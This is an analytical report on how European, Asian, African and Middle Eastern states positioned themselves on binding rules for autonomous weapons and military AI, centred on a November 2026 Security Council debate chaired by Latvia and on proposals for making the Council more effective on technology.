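Britain's preference for existing law on weapons is a little hard to reconcile with this. British officials could point out that armies already have detailed rules on whom they may attack, while the makers of frontier AI had hardly any rules. But merchant ships also had detailed rules, such as those on avoiding collisions, and governments still decided that ships without crews needed more. The agency planned to make its framework voluntary at first and mandatory in the 2030s. Countries could likewise start with a voluntary code for autonomous weapons and make it binding once armies had experience with it.

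Britain is also building the kind of system that worried Spoljaric. Its 2025 defence review announced a "digital targeting web", costing about £1 billion, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons and speed up attacks. People can still make every firing decision in such a network, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not affect it.

### Denmark and Greece

Latvia, Denmark, France, Greece and the United Kingdom endorsed the voluntary declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. The declaration, which doesn't prohibit any weapon, asks governments to test military AI properly, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and make sure people can switch off a system that behaves in unexpected ways.

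The endorsements are weak evidence of what these countries think about a treaty. Belgium endorsed the same declaration and still pressed for a protocol in Geneva. A government may see voluntary commitments as a first step towards binding ones, or as a way to avoid them.

In September 2025 Denmark closed several airports, including Copenhagen's, after reports of drones nearby. The prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the Copenhagen incident the most serious attack on Danish critical infrastructure so far. She said she couldn't rule out Russian involvement, but the authorities did not publicly prove who was responsible. Denmark also pays Ukrainian manufacturers to produce weapons for Ukraine's army, so it has an interest in what Ukraine's drones are allowed to do.

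The danger for Greece is mostly at sea. Greek companies control the world's largest merchant fleet. In July 2025, Yemen's Houthi movement attacked the Greek-operated cargo ship Eternity C with sea drones and rocket-propelled grenades. The ship sank and several of its crew died.

A treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't do much about an attack like that. Deliberately attacking a civilian cargo ship was already illegal, whether or not a person steered the boats. Also, the Houthis are an armed group, so they couldn't join a treaty between states. A treaty could help indirectly if it barred its members from supplying autonomous weapons to such groups.

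### The European Union

The EU isn't a UN member, but it takes part in open debates and can present a joint position. Its best recent statement on AI comes from António Costa, president of the European Council, who spoke to the General Assembly in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026) reports that Costa called for AI governance that is "accountable, transparent and regulated" and said a few major companies could not be left to regulate the industry.

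Costa wanted the UN to play a central role in setting global standards, and named the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as one way to set them. That forum covers only civilian AI, so his support for global rules is weak evidence of his position on weapons.

The EU's AI Act makes the same separation. It does not apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European company that sells software an army uses to propose bombing targets is therefore largely outside the Act, while one that sells software for sorting job applications has to meet detailed EU requirements.

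The EU does have one binding rule on autonomous weapons, in the 2021 regulation that created the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research and development. The fund can't pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons if people have no possibility of "meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack targets in "strikes against humans". It can still pay for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

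This is fairly close to the Red Cross's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. But it is much narrower than a ban because it applies only to EU funding, so a member state could develop the same weapon with its own budget. It is also arguable whether the rule covers the valley drone, which looks for launchers but will probably kill the soldiers inside them.

A stronger joint position would be hard to reach. All 27 members must normally agree on EU foreign policy, including Austria, which wants a binding protocol soon, and Germany, which preferred an "international instrument" in Geneva. General language about human control may be all they can agree on, so an EU statement can understate what many members want.

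### Ukraine

President Volodymyr Zelensky told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the world was in the most destructive arms race in history because it now included AI. He asked for global rules on how AI can be used in weapons, and said this was as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. He expected drones to attack infrastructure and people on their own soon. He did not say which weapons the rules should prohibit.

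Ukraine depends on drones more than almost any other country, and its engineers are making them more autonomous, mainly because of radio jamming. With many newer drones, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres, even without a connection.

This isn't an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, because a person selected the target. But the difference can be small. The vehicle might drive behind a barn after the connection is lost. If the software then ends the attack, the pilot's choice still decides what the drone may hit. If it instead attacks the first similar vehicle to come out, the software has selected a target, which may be a farmer's truck.

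Zelensky's request is therefore compatible with much of what Ukraine is doing. A treaty could allow a drone to follow a target that a pilot has marked but forbid it to choose another. Ukraine might not accept that limit while the war lasts, since a drone that loses its target and can't choose another is often wasted. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations under the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although that treaty doesn't provide for suspension.

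### Defence against Russia and limits on weapons

Governments near Russia have a serious case for keeping the option to use autonomous drones. Latvia has fewer than two million people, and Russia has more than 140 million. If every drone needs its own pilot, Latvia can fly only as many at once as it has trained pilots, but if one soldier can supervise twenty, a small army can defend a much longer stretch of border. Jamming strengthens the case because drones that need a constant connection may fail on the first day of an invasion.

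European governments have also seen how expensive it is to defend themselves without cheap drones. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO fighter jets shot some of them down with missiles that cost far more than the drones. The EU has since begun a drone defence initiative, which is meant to be fully working by the end of 2027.

But this need conflicts with a treaty less than it may appear to. Ukraine already uses small interceptor drones against Russian attack drones. An interceptor that chose its own targets would attack unmanned aircraft, mostly away from people on the ground. Supporters of the two-part approach would generally allow it with limits on area and time, as they would a warship's missile defences. The harder cases are drones that attack vehicles or soldiers on the ground, especially in towns where civilians remain.

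European states also don't divide neatly by alliance over the security argument. Belgium, a NATO member since the alliance began, co-sponsored the one-year timetable in Geneva, as did Austria and Ireland, which are outside NATO. Russia's neighbours have reached different conclusions about banned weapons. Finland and Poland left the mine treaty in early 2026, soon after the Baltic states, whereas Norway chose to stay.

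If Latvia joined a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons and Russia didn't, the protocol by itself wouldn't require Latvia to hold back against Russian forces, though humanitarian law would still protect civilians. Under Article 7 of the CCW, if one side in a war hasn't joined a protocol, the protocol binds its members only in their relations with each other, unless the other side agrees to apply it too. This weakens the common worry that a treaty would restrict law-abiding countries but not Russia. That worry was a strong argument against the mine treaty, whose members promise never to use the weapons "under any circumstances".

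This legal protection would only partly solve the problem. Armies have to buy weapons and train with them years before a war, and a parliament that had just approved a ban might refuse to pay for drones that broke it. A protocol could also impose testing duties that applied in peacetime. Even so, a government that wanted binding rules but feared Russia would have good reason to prefer the CCW to a new treaty written elsewhere, which might follow the mine treaty's model. Moving the negotiations out of Geneva could end Russia's veto but drive away the European countries that feel most threatened by its army.

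## What did states from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East say?

On 24 November 2026, India told the Security Council that people must always be responsible for the use of autonomous weapons. Pakistan said that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control, and Bahrain wanted accountability for those who supply armed groups with military AI. In the published reports of their speeches, none of the three asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

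This account is based only on those three statements. It does not cover anything said by the Council's other elected members from these regions (Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Panama and Somalia) or by non-members such as Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Japan and South Korea. They may well have spoken, and any speeches would be in the UN's verbatim record.

| State | Speaker | Main request | Binding rules |
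|---|---|---|---|
| India (not a Council member) | Parvathaneni Harish | Keep human judgement and oversight of weapons, and stop shutting poorer countries out of technology | Wants to deal with autonomous weapons in the CCW; no reported call for a treaty |
| Pakistan | Syed Haider Shah | Keep nuclear decisions under human control, and never use AI to target nuclear command systems | Wants a ban on such targeting, but did not say in what form |
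| Bahrain | Jamal Fares Alrowaiei | Hold suppliers of armed groups to account | Recalled its 2024 call for a treaty on AI development |

### India on oversight and a treaty

Harish said that lethal autonomous weapons raised legitimate legal and ethical questions, which India wanted to address within the CCW. He called human judgement and oversight essential, "taking into account the operational context and characteristics of the weapons system", as quoted in Webindia123's *India stresses human oversight in AI use during conflicts* (2026).

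The reference to context gives armies a lot of discretion, as Britain's policy does. Most supporters of a treaty also think control should vary with context, but they want a common minimum, which Harish apparently did not propose.

He also said that responsibility for using these weapons must always rest with humans. Responsibility is different from control, because an army could put an officer on trial for launching a drone that hit a farmer's truck even if nobody could have stopped the drone by the time it struck. The threat of a trial might make officers more careful, but a trial would not undo the harm to the farmer.

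In his reported remarks, Harish neither endorsed nor rejected a treaty, and he didn't mention the failure in Geneva three days earlier. His choice of the CCW as the forum still matters, because it decides by consensus and India can block any rule there. India has long argued in Geneva that a binding treaty would be premature, and it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

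India has better reasons for preferring the CCW than the veto it has there. The United States, Russia, China and Israel all belong to it, so a rule agreed there could cover the most advanced armies. India also has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, and would not want limits that either could avoid by staying out of a treaty.

### Pakistan on nuclear command

Shah agreed with Guterres that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He went further, saying that nobody should ever use AI to target nuclear command, control and communications systems, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). These systems include the command posts and radio links through which leaders send orders to their forces.

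A country may act rashly if it expects to lose these systems. If AI let one country find all its rival's command posts in an afternoon, the rival might fear that it could no longer order retaliation once a war began. It might then give officers in the field authority to launch nuclear weapons on their own, or plan to launch at the first warning. Either step would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, even if the first country never meant to attack.

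Shah's ban would be hard to enforce. Software that searches satellite pictures for tank brigades will also find command posts, and the same radio network may carry orders to both nuclear and conventional forces. Banning only the use of AI is also a little odd, since an attack that people planned with paper maps would be just as dangerous.

India and Pakistan could build on their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, under which they exchange lists of those sites every January. But the lists cover sites such as reactors and fuel plants, and neither country would give the other a list of its secret command posts. Pakistan has more to gain from a ban than India does, because its conventional forces are smaller and it has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

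Shah's request for "measures of restraint and confidence-building" is more practical. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that came down more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan, and India took two days to acknowledge the accident publicly. An AI system that mistook such a missile for the start of an attack might recommend retaliation before anyone in Delhi knew what had happened. The two countries already warn each other of ballistic missile tests. They could also agree to report accidents, including those with cruise missiles and drones, within minutes.

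IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies* (2026) quotes Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft vice-president, as saying that attackers can now turn a newly found software flaw into a working cyberattack in less than 24 hours. This speed gives governments less time to verify what happened or explain their intentions to each other.

### How far apart India and Pakistan are

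The two speeches used similar wording. Harish spoke of human judgement and "oversight", while Pakistan's mission quoted Shah as saying that human judgement and "control" must remain central to the design, development and deployment of new technologies (The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns nuclear weapons must remain under 'human control'* (2026)). "Control" is usually the stronger word, but Shah was talking about technology in general, and the reports don't quote him on autonomous weapons.

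Pakistan's record on those weapons is very different from India's. In 2013 it became the first country to call for a ban on them, and in 2023 it proposed a binding protocol in Geneva. Press reports of Shah's speech give no indication of this record.

The two countries' rivalry also affects how they talk about these weapons. At South Korea's AI debate in September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said the fighting with India that May was the first time one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. Pakistan had reported that India sent Israeli-made Harop drones, which can circle over an area and dive on a radar when it switches on. An operator can also steer a Harop to its target, so whether Asif's description was right depends on how India used them.

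On 24 November, states differed most clearly over where to negotiate. Shah wanted them to discuss the development and use of new technologies in "representative and inclusive forums with universal participation" under the UN. The CCW doesn't fit that description well, since about half of Africa's states have never joined. Taken literally, Shah's words suggest the General Assembly, where India would have no veto.

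But Pakistan would not necessarily accept decisions by majority vote. Since 2009 it has used the consensus rule in the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva, to hold up talks on a treaty that would ban producing material for nuclear weapons. It thought such a treaty would lock in India's advantage.

Geo News, which carried a report by Pakistan's state news agency, wrote that Pakistan wanted "strict global guardrails and regulatory frameworks". Shah's quoted sentences do not include the word "binding", so it is unclear whether he meant a treaty.

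### Where the other elected members stand on a treaty

Panama and Colombia, also members of the Council, had already taken positions elsewhere. Panama was one of the seven countries that wanted the Geneva conference to order a draft protocol within a year. Both took part in a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023, where more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations.

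Liberia belongs to the West African bloc ECOWAS, whose members called for a binding instrument at a meeting in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. That call is weaker evidence of Liberia's view than Panama's proposal in Geneva is of Panama's, because a government can join a regional statement and then do little about it.

Armed groups in Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo can already do a lot of harm with drones that people steer, which is a more immediate worry for both countries than weapons that choose their own targets.

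### Drones in the hands of armed groups

Bahrain's Alrowaiei warned that armed groups and terrorist organisations were increasingly using AI to develop their military capabilities. He wanted to hold to account anyone who passes them the technology or its components in violation of Security Council resolutions, according to *البحرين تحذر من تنامي استخدام الجماعات المسلحة* (2026) in the Bahraini newspaper Akhbar Al-Khaleej.

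This is a request to enforce existing rules. The Council has arms embargoes on al-Shabaab in Somalia, on armed groups in the eastern Congo and on the Houthis in Yemen, and every UN member must obey them. Enforcement is difficult because many drone parts are ordinary goods. A small electric motor can power a hobbyist's drone or one that carries a grenade, and a shop that sells a hundred of them may not know where they will end up. Investigators can sometimes trace the serial numbers, but only after the drones have been used.

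African states have good reason to worry about such weapons. Jihadist groups in Mali and Burkina Faso drop explosives from cheap commercial drones, and in 2025 the Somali branch of Islamic State used armed drones against forces in the northern region of Puntland. Drones let groups that could never afford an aircraft attack army bases from the air. Colombia has also had such attacks. In July 2024 a grenade dropped from a drone killed a ten-year-old boy in the southwest, and the authorities blamed a rebel faction.

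A treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to stop these attacks or ones like the Houthi attack on the Eternity C. It could require its members to prevent armed groups from getting software that helps drones resist jamming, but copying such software is easier than smuggling a motor.

Harish also worried about terrorists and other armed groups misusing AI. He added that "incomplete, inaccurate, or deliberately manipulated data" could undermine decision-making. For instance, if a group circulated fake pictures of an army massing at a border, an early-warning system that collects pictures from social media might raise a false alarm.

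Bahrain's own losses came mainly from a state, Iran. Alrowaiei told the Council that Iranian missiles and drones had hit industrial plants, energy facilities and digital infrastructure since 28 February, when the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. By early July Bahrain had counted 808 attacks (605 by armed drones) that killed three civilians and wounded 465 other people (Arab News' *Bahrain FM demands Security Council action after Iranian attacks* (2026)). Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet.

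Iran's best-known long-range attack drones fly to coordinates that someone enters before launch, so they are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense. Bahrain's experience therefore supports enforcing the law against attacks on civilian sites more than it supports new rules on autonomy.

Alrowaiei instead recalled that Bahrain's crown prince had asked the General Assembly in 2024 for an international treaty to regulate AI development. He also said Bahrain supported a Finnish-Norwegian initiative on controlling advanced AI models. A treaty on how companies develop AI might limit the information a terrorist could get from a model, but it could leave armies free to use autonomous weapons.

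### Unequal access to technology

Harish objected to export controls and licensing procedures that widen the gap between rich countries and the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. According to IANS, he denounced a tendency to treat these countries as "mere consumers" with no say in how others develop, regulate and deploy AI. Guterres made a similar point when he called AI "a question of power". Xinhua reported that China's ambassador asked for support to help the Global South catch up.

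Harish also said that AI systems can carry biases related to language, gender and social background. Suppose a peacekeeping mission in Somalia buys software trained mostly on English to scan local radio for threats. It may miss a threat in Somali or flag a joke as one, and the people affected by these errors will have had no part in testing it.

India has experience of what it calls "technology denial". Several countries restricted sales to it after its nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998. In the early 1990s the United States pressured Russia into dropping a plan to share the technology for a powerful rocket engine with India, partly because the technology might help India build missiles. India successfully flew its own engine in 2014. The restriction did not stop India but delayed it by about two decades, which supporters of the restriction might count as a success. It also held up civilian satellites.

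However, India accepts some export controls. In 2017 it joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on weapons and on goods with military uses. It also wants to keep technology away from terrorists, which requires some checks on buyers. So it seems to object mainly to controls that shut out whole countries, or that a few powerful states use to stay ahead. Harish criticised the use of technology for "strategic one-upmanship".

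Sellers can't be sure what buyers will do with the technology, as with the American controls on chips for China. That is a reason to check who uses it, but it doesn't justify excluding poorer countries from writing the rules.

In the talks on autonomous weapons, developing countries have also worried that a treaty could become an excuse to deny them civilian uses of the same technology. In 2019 CCW states adopted a principle that their work should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. A treaty that regulated how armies use a weapon, but not its components, would partly address that concern.

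India and Pakistan largely agree on access to AI. In September, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned against technological exclusion and backed a Chinese-led initiative on AI cooperation (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026)). India has promoted its own February summit, where more than 90 countries endorsed a declaration on wider access to AI. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, an Indian minister said developing countries needed more support to help make the rules, according to *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026).

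India is seeking election to the Security Council, with AI and maritime security among its priorities (IANS's *AI, maritime security priorities in India's pursuit of UNSC election* (2026)). Developing countries hold most of the votes in that election, which gives India another reason to speak for the Global South.

### What peacekeepers need

India and Pakistan are both among the largest suppliers of UN peacekeepers, so drones directly threaten their soldiers. A photograph in Global Issues' report on the debate shows Pakistani peacekeepers on patrol near the site of a drone attack in Abyei, which Sudan and South Sudan both claim. In December 2025, drones hit the same mission's base in Kadugli, Sudan, and killed six Bangladeshi peacekeepers.

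Harish wanted to use technology to protect civilians, peacekeepers and humanitarian workers. He said that AI tools, satellite images and digital platforms could help the UN anticipate crises. Alrowaiei asked for diplomacy that responds to early signs of escalation and uses shared assessments to support mediators and peacekeepers. He thought the Council's new informal expert group on technology could help with this. La Estrella de Panamá's *Canciller Martínez-Acha* (2026) reports that in September Panama's foreign minister, Martínez-Acha, also named early warning and ceasefire monitoring as good uses of new technology.

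The UN first flew surveillance drones in 2013, in the eastern Congo, to watch for armed groups in areas that foot patrols could hardly cover. The harder problem has been getting permission from host governments. A government may welcome a drone that films rebels but object to one that films its own troops burning a village. Harish said that the use of technology in conflicts should respect sovereignty, which suggests that India would let the host government decide whether to allow drones. That would protect smaller countries from spying, but it would also let an abusive government stop a UN mission from observing its abuses.

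Defending a base also has drawbacks. A jammer that brings down an attacking drone can cut off the peacekeepers' own radios or disturb an aid flight. Poorer countries that send troops often can't afford better equipment, so someone else would have to pay for it, and the reports of the three speeches contain no proposal about who that would be.

### Civilians as test subjects

"Today's wars have become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting," Guterres told the Council. The reports do not attribute this argument to India, Pakistan or Bahrain, although it concerns many of the countries Harish said he was worried about. If companies and armies test new weapons in real wars, the people living in the war zones are most at risk from mistakes.

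In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in 2020 to hunt down retreating fighters. It said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that any drone had chosen its own target, and the targets it described were fighters and convoys rather than civilians. Ukraine has openly invited foreign companies to test weapons at the front since July 2025.

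Armies learn things in battle that they can't learn on a test range, and a weapon that failed in smoke or under jamming may be safer once engineers have fixed it. A soldier defending his own country may reasonably accept that risk, but the villagers below haven't agreed to it and are unlikely to see the results. Strict testing before use, of the kind the Pentagon's directive requires, would protect them better, but only if importing armies have to meet the same standard as the armies that make the weapons.

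## Did an outcome document follow?

No outcome document from the debate of 24 November 2026 had come to light by 6 December, whether a resolution, a presidential statement, a summary by Latvia, a joint statement by several members or remarks to the press. One may still exist, because the UN's own coverage of the meeting and Security Council Report's preview of it and forecast for December, which would normally settle the question, were not available. The most lasting result of Latvia's work on technology may be an informal expert group, which first met six days before the debate.

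### Which kinds of text are still possible

The Council very probably did not adopt a resolution. It votes on resolutions in public, and the UN announces the result the same day. News agencies from several countries covered the debate and would have led with a vote, but no report of one is available.

A presidential statement is also unlikely, though the evidence is weaker. Before the Council's counter-terrorism meeting on 11 September, UN News reported, in an article republished by Global Issues, that members were about to adopt one. The UN News page on Latvia's debate, also republished by Global Issues, has no such notice. But members sometimes agree on the wording at the last minute, or weeks after a debate.

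A summary by the presidency is much harder to rule out. Latvia could send one to the Secretary-General as a letter long after the debate, so its absence after twelve days means little. Each presidency is also expected to write an assessment of its month, and Latvia will probably describe the debate in its own.

Several members could also have made a joint statement, which diplomats usually read to reporters outside the chamber. It would commit only the countries that joined it. Rinkēvičs's national statement isn't an outcome document.

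The verbatim record will show whether the president read out a statement in the Council's name, but not whether a summary or joint statement came later.

### The Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security

Latvia and Greece set up this group within the Council, and it first met on 18 November. No list of its members or account of the meeting is available, so it is unclear whether China, Russia and the United States take part. Greece leaves the Council at the end of December, so Latvia will probably need a new partner to help run the group.

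Security Council Report had recommended a group with this name in March 2026. It wanted the group to give technology more sustained attention and bring it into subjects already on the Council's agenda, such as peacekeeping and sanctions.

An informal group like this one can be created without a Council vote, so nobody can veto its creation. But it can't adopt anything in the Council's name, require a government to do anything, or make an official or a company appear before it. The Council's sanctions committees, by contrast, were created by Council votes and have formal powers, such as adding people to a list of those whose assets states must freeze.

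The group can still invite experts, compare information and suggest wording to the diplomats who negotiate the Council's texts. Suppose the Council is about to renew the mandate of a peacekeeping mission whose base drones have attacked. The group could ask the mission's staff what equipment they lack and whether jammers would interfere with aid flights. One of its members could then propose a paragraph on drone defence for the new mandate. The paragraph would have legal force only if the Council adopted it.

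The Council's experience with climate change suggests how much such a group can achieve. In 2020 ten of the 15 members formed an informal expert group on climate and security, without China, Russia or the United States. The Council has mentioned climate in the mandates of some missions, including the one in Somalia. But in December 2021 Russia vetoed a general resolution on climate and security proposed by Ireland and Niger.

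The technology group will probably face a similar limit. It could help members agree on what a particular mission needs, but any permanent member could still block a general rule on autonomous weapons. Agreement on a mission's needs would still be useful to peacekeepers, who already face drones.

### What earlier meetings produced

The Council met on AI seven times between July 2023 and the end of October 2026, according to Global Issues. Security Council Report's *Technologies* records that it has also discussed cybersecurity, ransomware attacks on hospitals and commercial spyware. Few of these meetings led to an agreed text. The table compares Latvia's debate with some of the Council's other meetings on technology.

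| Date | Subject | Convened by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2021 | Technology and peacekeeping | India | Presidential statement |
| 21 October 2024 | Scientific developments and security | Switzerland | Presidential statement |
| 19 December 2024 | AI | United States | No agreed text available |
| 24 September 2025 | AI | South Korea | No agreed text available |
| 11 September 2026 | Counter-terrorism, including AI and drones | France held the presidency | Presidential statement planned; adoption unconfirmed |
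| October 2026 | Digital technology and children in war | Greece | Resolution 2832, adopted unanimously |
| 29 October 2026 | Technology and maritime security | Greece | No agreed text available |
| 24 November 2026 | Technology and conflict resolution | Latvia | No text found by 6 December |

The closest comparison is South Korea's debate, which was also a high-level open debate and was chaired by the country's president, Lee Jae Myung. In its concept note, South Korea asked states only to exchange views, so the lack of an agreed text would not have been a failure by its own standard. The debate also helped sustain attention to the subject, since Latvia used it to promise to take the subject up.

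Switzerland got further in October 2024 with a presidential statement it drafted on science, technology and innovation. It is the only presidential statement in Security Council Report's selected list, *UN Documents for Technologies*. Its subject was much broader than military AI, and members could agree that the Council should pay attention to science without agreeing to limit any weapon.

Greece's resolution on digital technologies and children in armed conflict passed in October 2026 with 15 votes and more than 90 co-sponsors, according to the Greek news site iefimerida. It deals with how these technologies contribute to abuses of children and how they can help prevent them. The Greek broadcaster Skai reported that Greece's ambassador, Aglaia Balta, emphasised the recruitment of children through social networks and messaging services.

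Armed groups in Colombia have used TikTok videos showing money, motorbikes and guns to attract teenagers. A recruiter no longer has to visit a village, and parents may not know that anyone has contacted their child.

Ten days after the news of that vote, the Council held Greece's debate on technology and maritime security. At the start of the month, iefimerida reported that Greece had given the debate high priority and that its prime minister was due to preside. No agreed text from the debate is available. A prime minister in the chair can draw attention to a subject without getting the other 14 members to agree, although India obtained a presidential statement when its prime minister chaired a maritime debate in August 2021.

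### The disputed words on terrorism

The counter-terrorism meeting on 11 September marked 25 years since the attacks on New York and Washington. UN News expected the briefers to focus on militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit people and plan attacks. Members held talks on a planned presidential statement, but UN News did not report which wording on technology was in dispute. There is no available confirmation that members adopted the statement.

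Encryption is one plausible source of disagreement, even among governments that could all sincerely oppose terrorism. Suppose a draft asked states to stop terrorists from misusing encrypted messages. One government might read this as a request for better police work, and another as permission to make companies weaken everyone's encryption. A third might use it against journalists it calls terrorists.

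Members have agreed on such language before. In October 2022 the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee, which includes all 15 members, met in India and adopted the Delhi Declaration on terrorists' use of new technology. It covered drones, online propaganda and new ways of paying for attacks. The committee followed it with non-binding guiding principles on drones.

### Why children and terrorists are easier subjects than armies

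These agreements mostly concern what armed groups may do, or whom everyone should protect. None of them requires a permanent member to give up a weapon. The Council has even made binding law of this kind. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to stop terrorists and other private groups from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but the five permanent members could keep their own nuclear weapons.

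The same approach might work for some autonomous weapons. The Council could order states to keep them away from armed groups. Bahrain's remarks in November suggested it should do this for military AI more generally. The United States, China and Russia would have reasons to support such an order. But it wouldn't restrict their own armies, and it would be harder to enforce than resolution 1540 because software is easy to copy.

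In a study, Security Council Report concluded that divisions among states, especially the permanent members, had limited agreement on formal texts about technology. The study's summary describes the Council's involvement as limited, fragmented and politically contested.

Russia's objection to the Council as a forum for AI is one of these divisions, but Russia still raises technology there when it suits its interests. In December 2025 it convened a meeting on the risks of uncontrolled use of satellites in low Earth orbit. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink satellites, which operate in low Earth orbit, to communicate and to control some of its drones. The meeting followed the "Arria formula", an informal format that any Council member can use and that produces no decision. Greece, together with France and others, had used the same format to discuss AI in April 2025.

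Disagreement between governments is only part of the explanation, according to *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 study from the NYU Center on International Cooperation. The Council's usual methods assume that members can identify who did what, which is harder when a private company wrote the software, an army adjusted it and no outsider can see why it selected a target.

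The study identifies five practical gaps. The Council has no regular source of technical advice on AI, and it doesn't consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries. Its existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm. Members haven't worked out when AI might amount to a threat to peace under the UN Charter, and they have been slower than the rest of the UN to use AI in the Council's own work.

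Yet the study identifies a lack of political will as a bigger obstacle than a lack of institutional tools. This seems right, since the Council can already question experts, monitor arms embargoes and change peacekeeping mandates. Better technical advice might help members write a good rule on autonomous weapons, but a lack of information doesn't explain why some countries resisted binding rules in Geneva after years of expert meetings.

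### What the two studies recommend

Neither study relies on the Council to adopt a major resolution on AI. The NYU study says that a dedicated subsidiary body or a new agenda item would need more consensus among the permanent members than exists. It recommends that the Council adapt its existing bodies and meetings, including through regular briefings on AI and better analysis of AI's role in particular conflicts.

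The Council could start with monitoring. The UN panel that reported on Kargu-2 drones in Libya was there to monitor the Council's arms embargo, not to study autonomous weapons. If the Council asked all such panels to examine the software in weapons they find, governments would have better evidence about how armies and armed groups use it. But any permanent member can veto a panel's renewal, as Russia did in March 2024 with the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

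The study also recommends that members clarify Article 39 of the Charter, under which the Council decides whether something threatens peace. Such a finding allows it to impose sanctions or authorise force. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace, so the threat doesn't have to be an invasion. A large transfer of autonomous drones to an armed group might qualify too. A finding about a permanent member's own drones would be much harder to get, because that member could veto it.

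Security Council Report wants the Council's attention to technology to depend less on who holds the presidency. Besides the expert group, it proposes that interested members make voluntary commitments. Members have done this on women, peace and security since 2021, promising, for example, to invite more women to brief the Council. A commitment to hold one meeting a year on technology wouldn't bind other members, but it could keep the Council discussing the subject after Greece and Latvia leave.

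The study also proposes that the UN Secretariat keep an "aide memoire", a collection of wording on technology that the Council has already accepted, and includes a first version. Diplomats often settle disputes by returning to old wording, because governments find it awkward to reject a sentence they have already accepted. If Greece's resolution contains a useful phrase about messaging services, a diplomat drafting a text on Somalia could copy it. But old wording can also become a limit when a government refuses to go beyond it.

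Security Council Report suggests regular exchanges between the Council and the General Assembly's new Global Mechanism on information security, as well as a working group that would include organisations other than governments. Companies would be useful in such a group because they run much of the infrastructure that attackers target, but they also sell to armies, so members would have to treat some of their advice with caution.

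According to the NYU study, permanent members that are developing military AI are likely to resist regulation, and agreement is more likely on using AI in prevention and peace operations. The Council held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts on 2 September 2026. Starting with these uses is sensible if it leads to better protection for peacekeepers or earlier warnings of violence. But success with mediation software wouldn't bring the permanent members much closer to a rule on weapons, because they would still have the same reasons to keep those weapons.

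The NYU study gives a more optimistic view of the effect of debates that end without an agreed text. It argues that states contribute to customary international law when they keep using phrases such as "meaningful human control". Customary law develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. A customary rule could bind countries that never signed a treaty on autonomous weapons.

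This argument is partly right, since governments do find it harder to defend a practice they have condemned for years. But a speech in favour of human control doesn't show that the speaker thinks the law already requires it, and armies may meanwhile be buying drones that need less human control. A state that objects clearly and consistently while a customary rule is forming can also usually avoid being bound by it. Even without such an objection, a customary rule of "meaningful human control" would be too vague to settle much.
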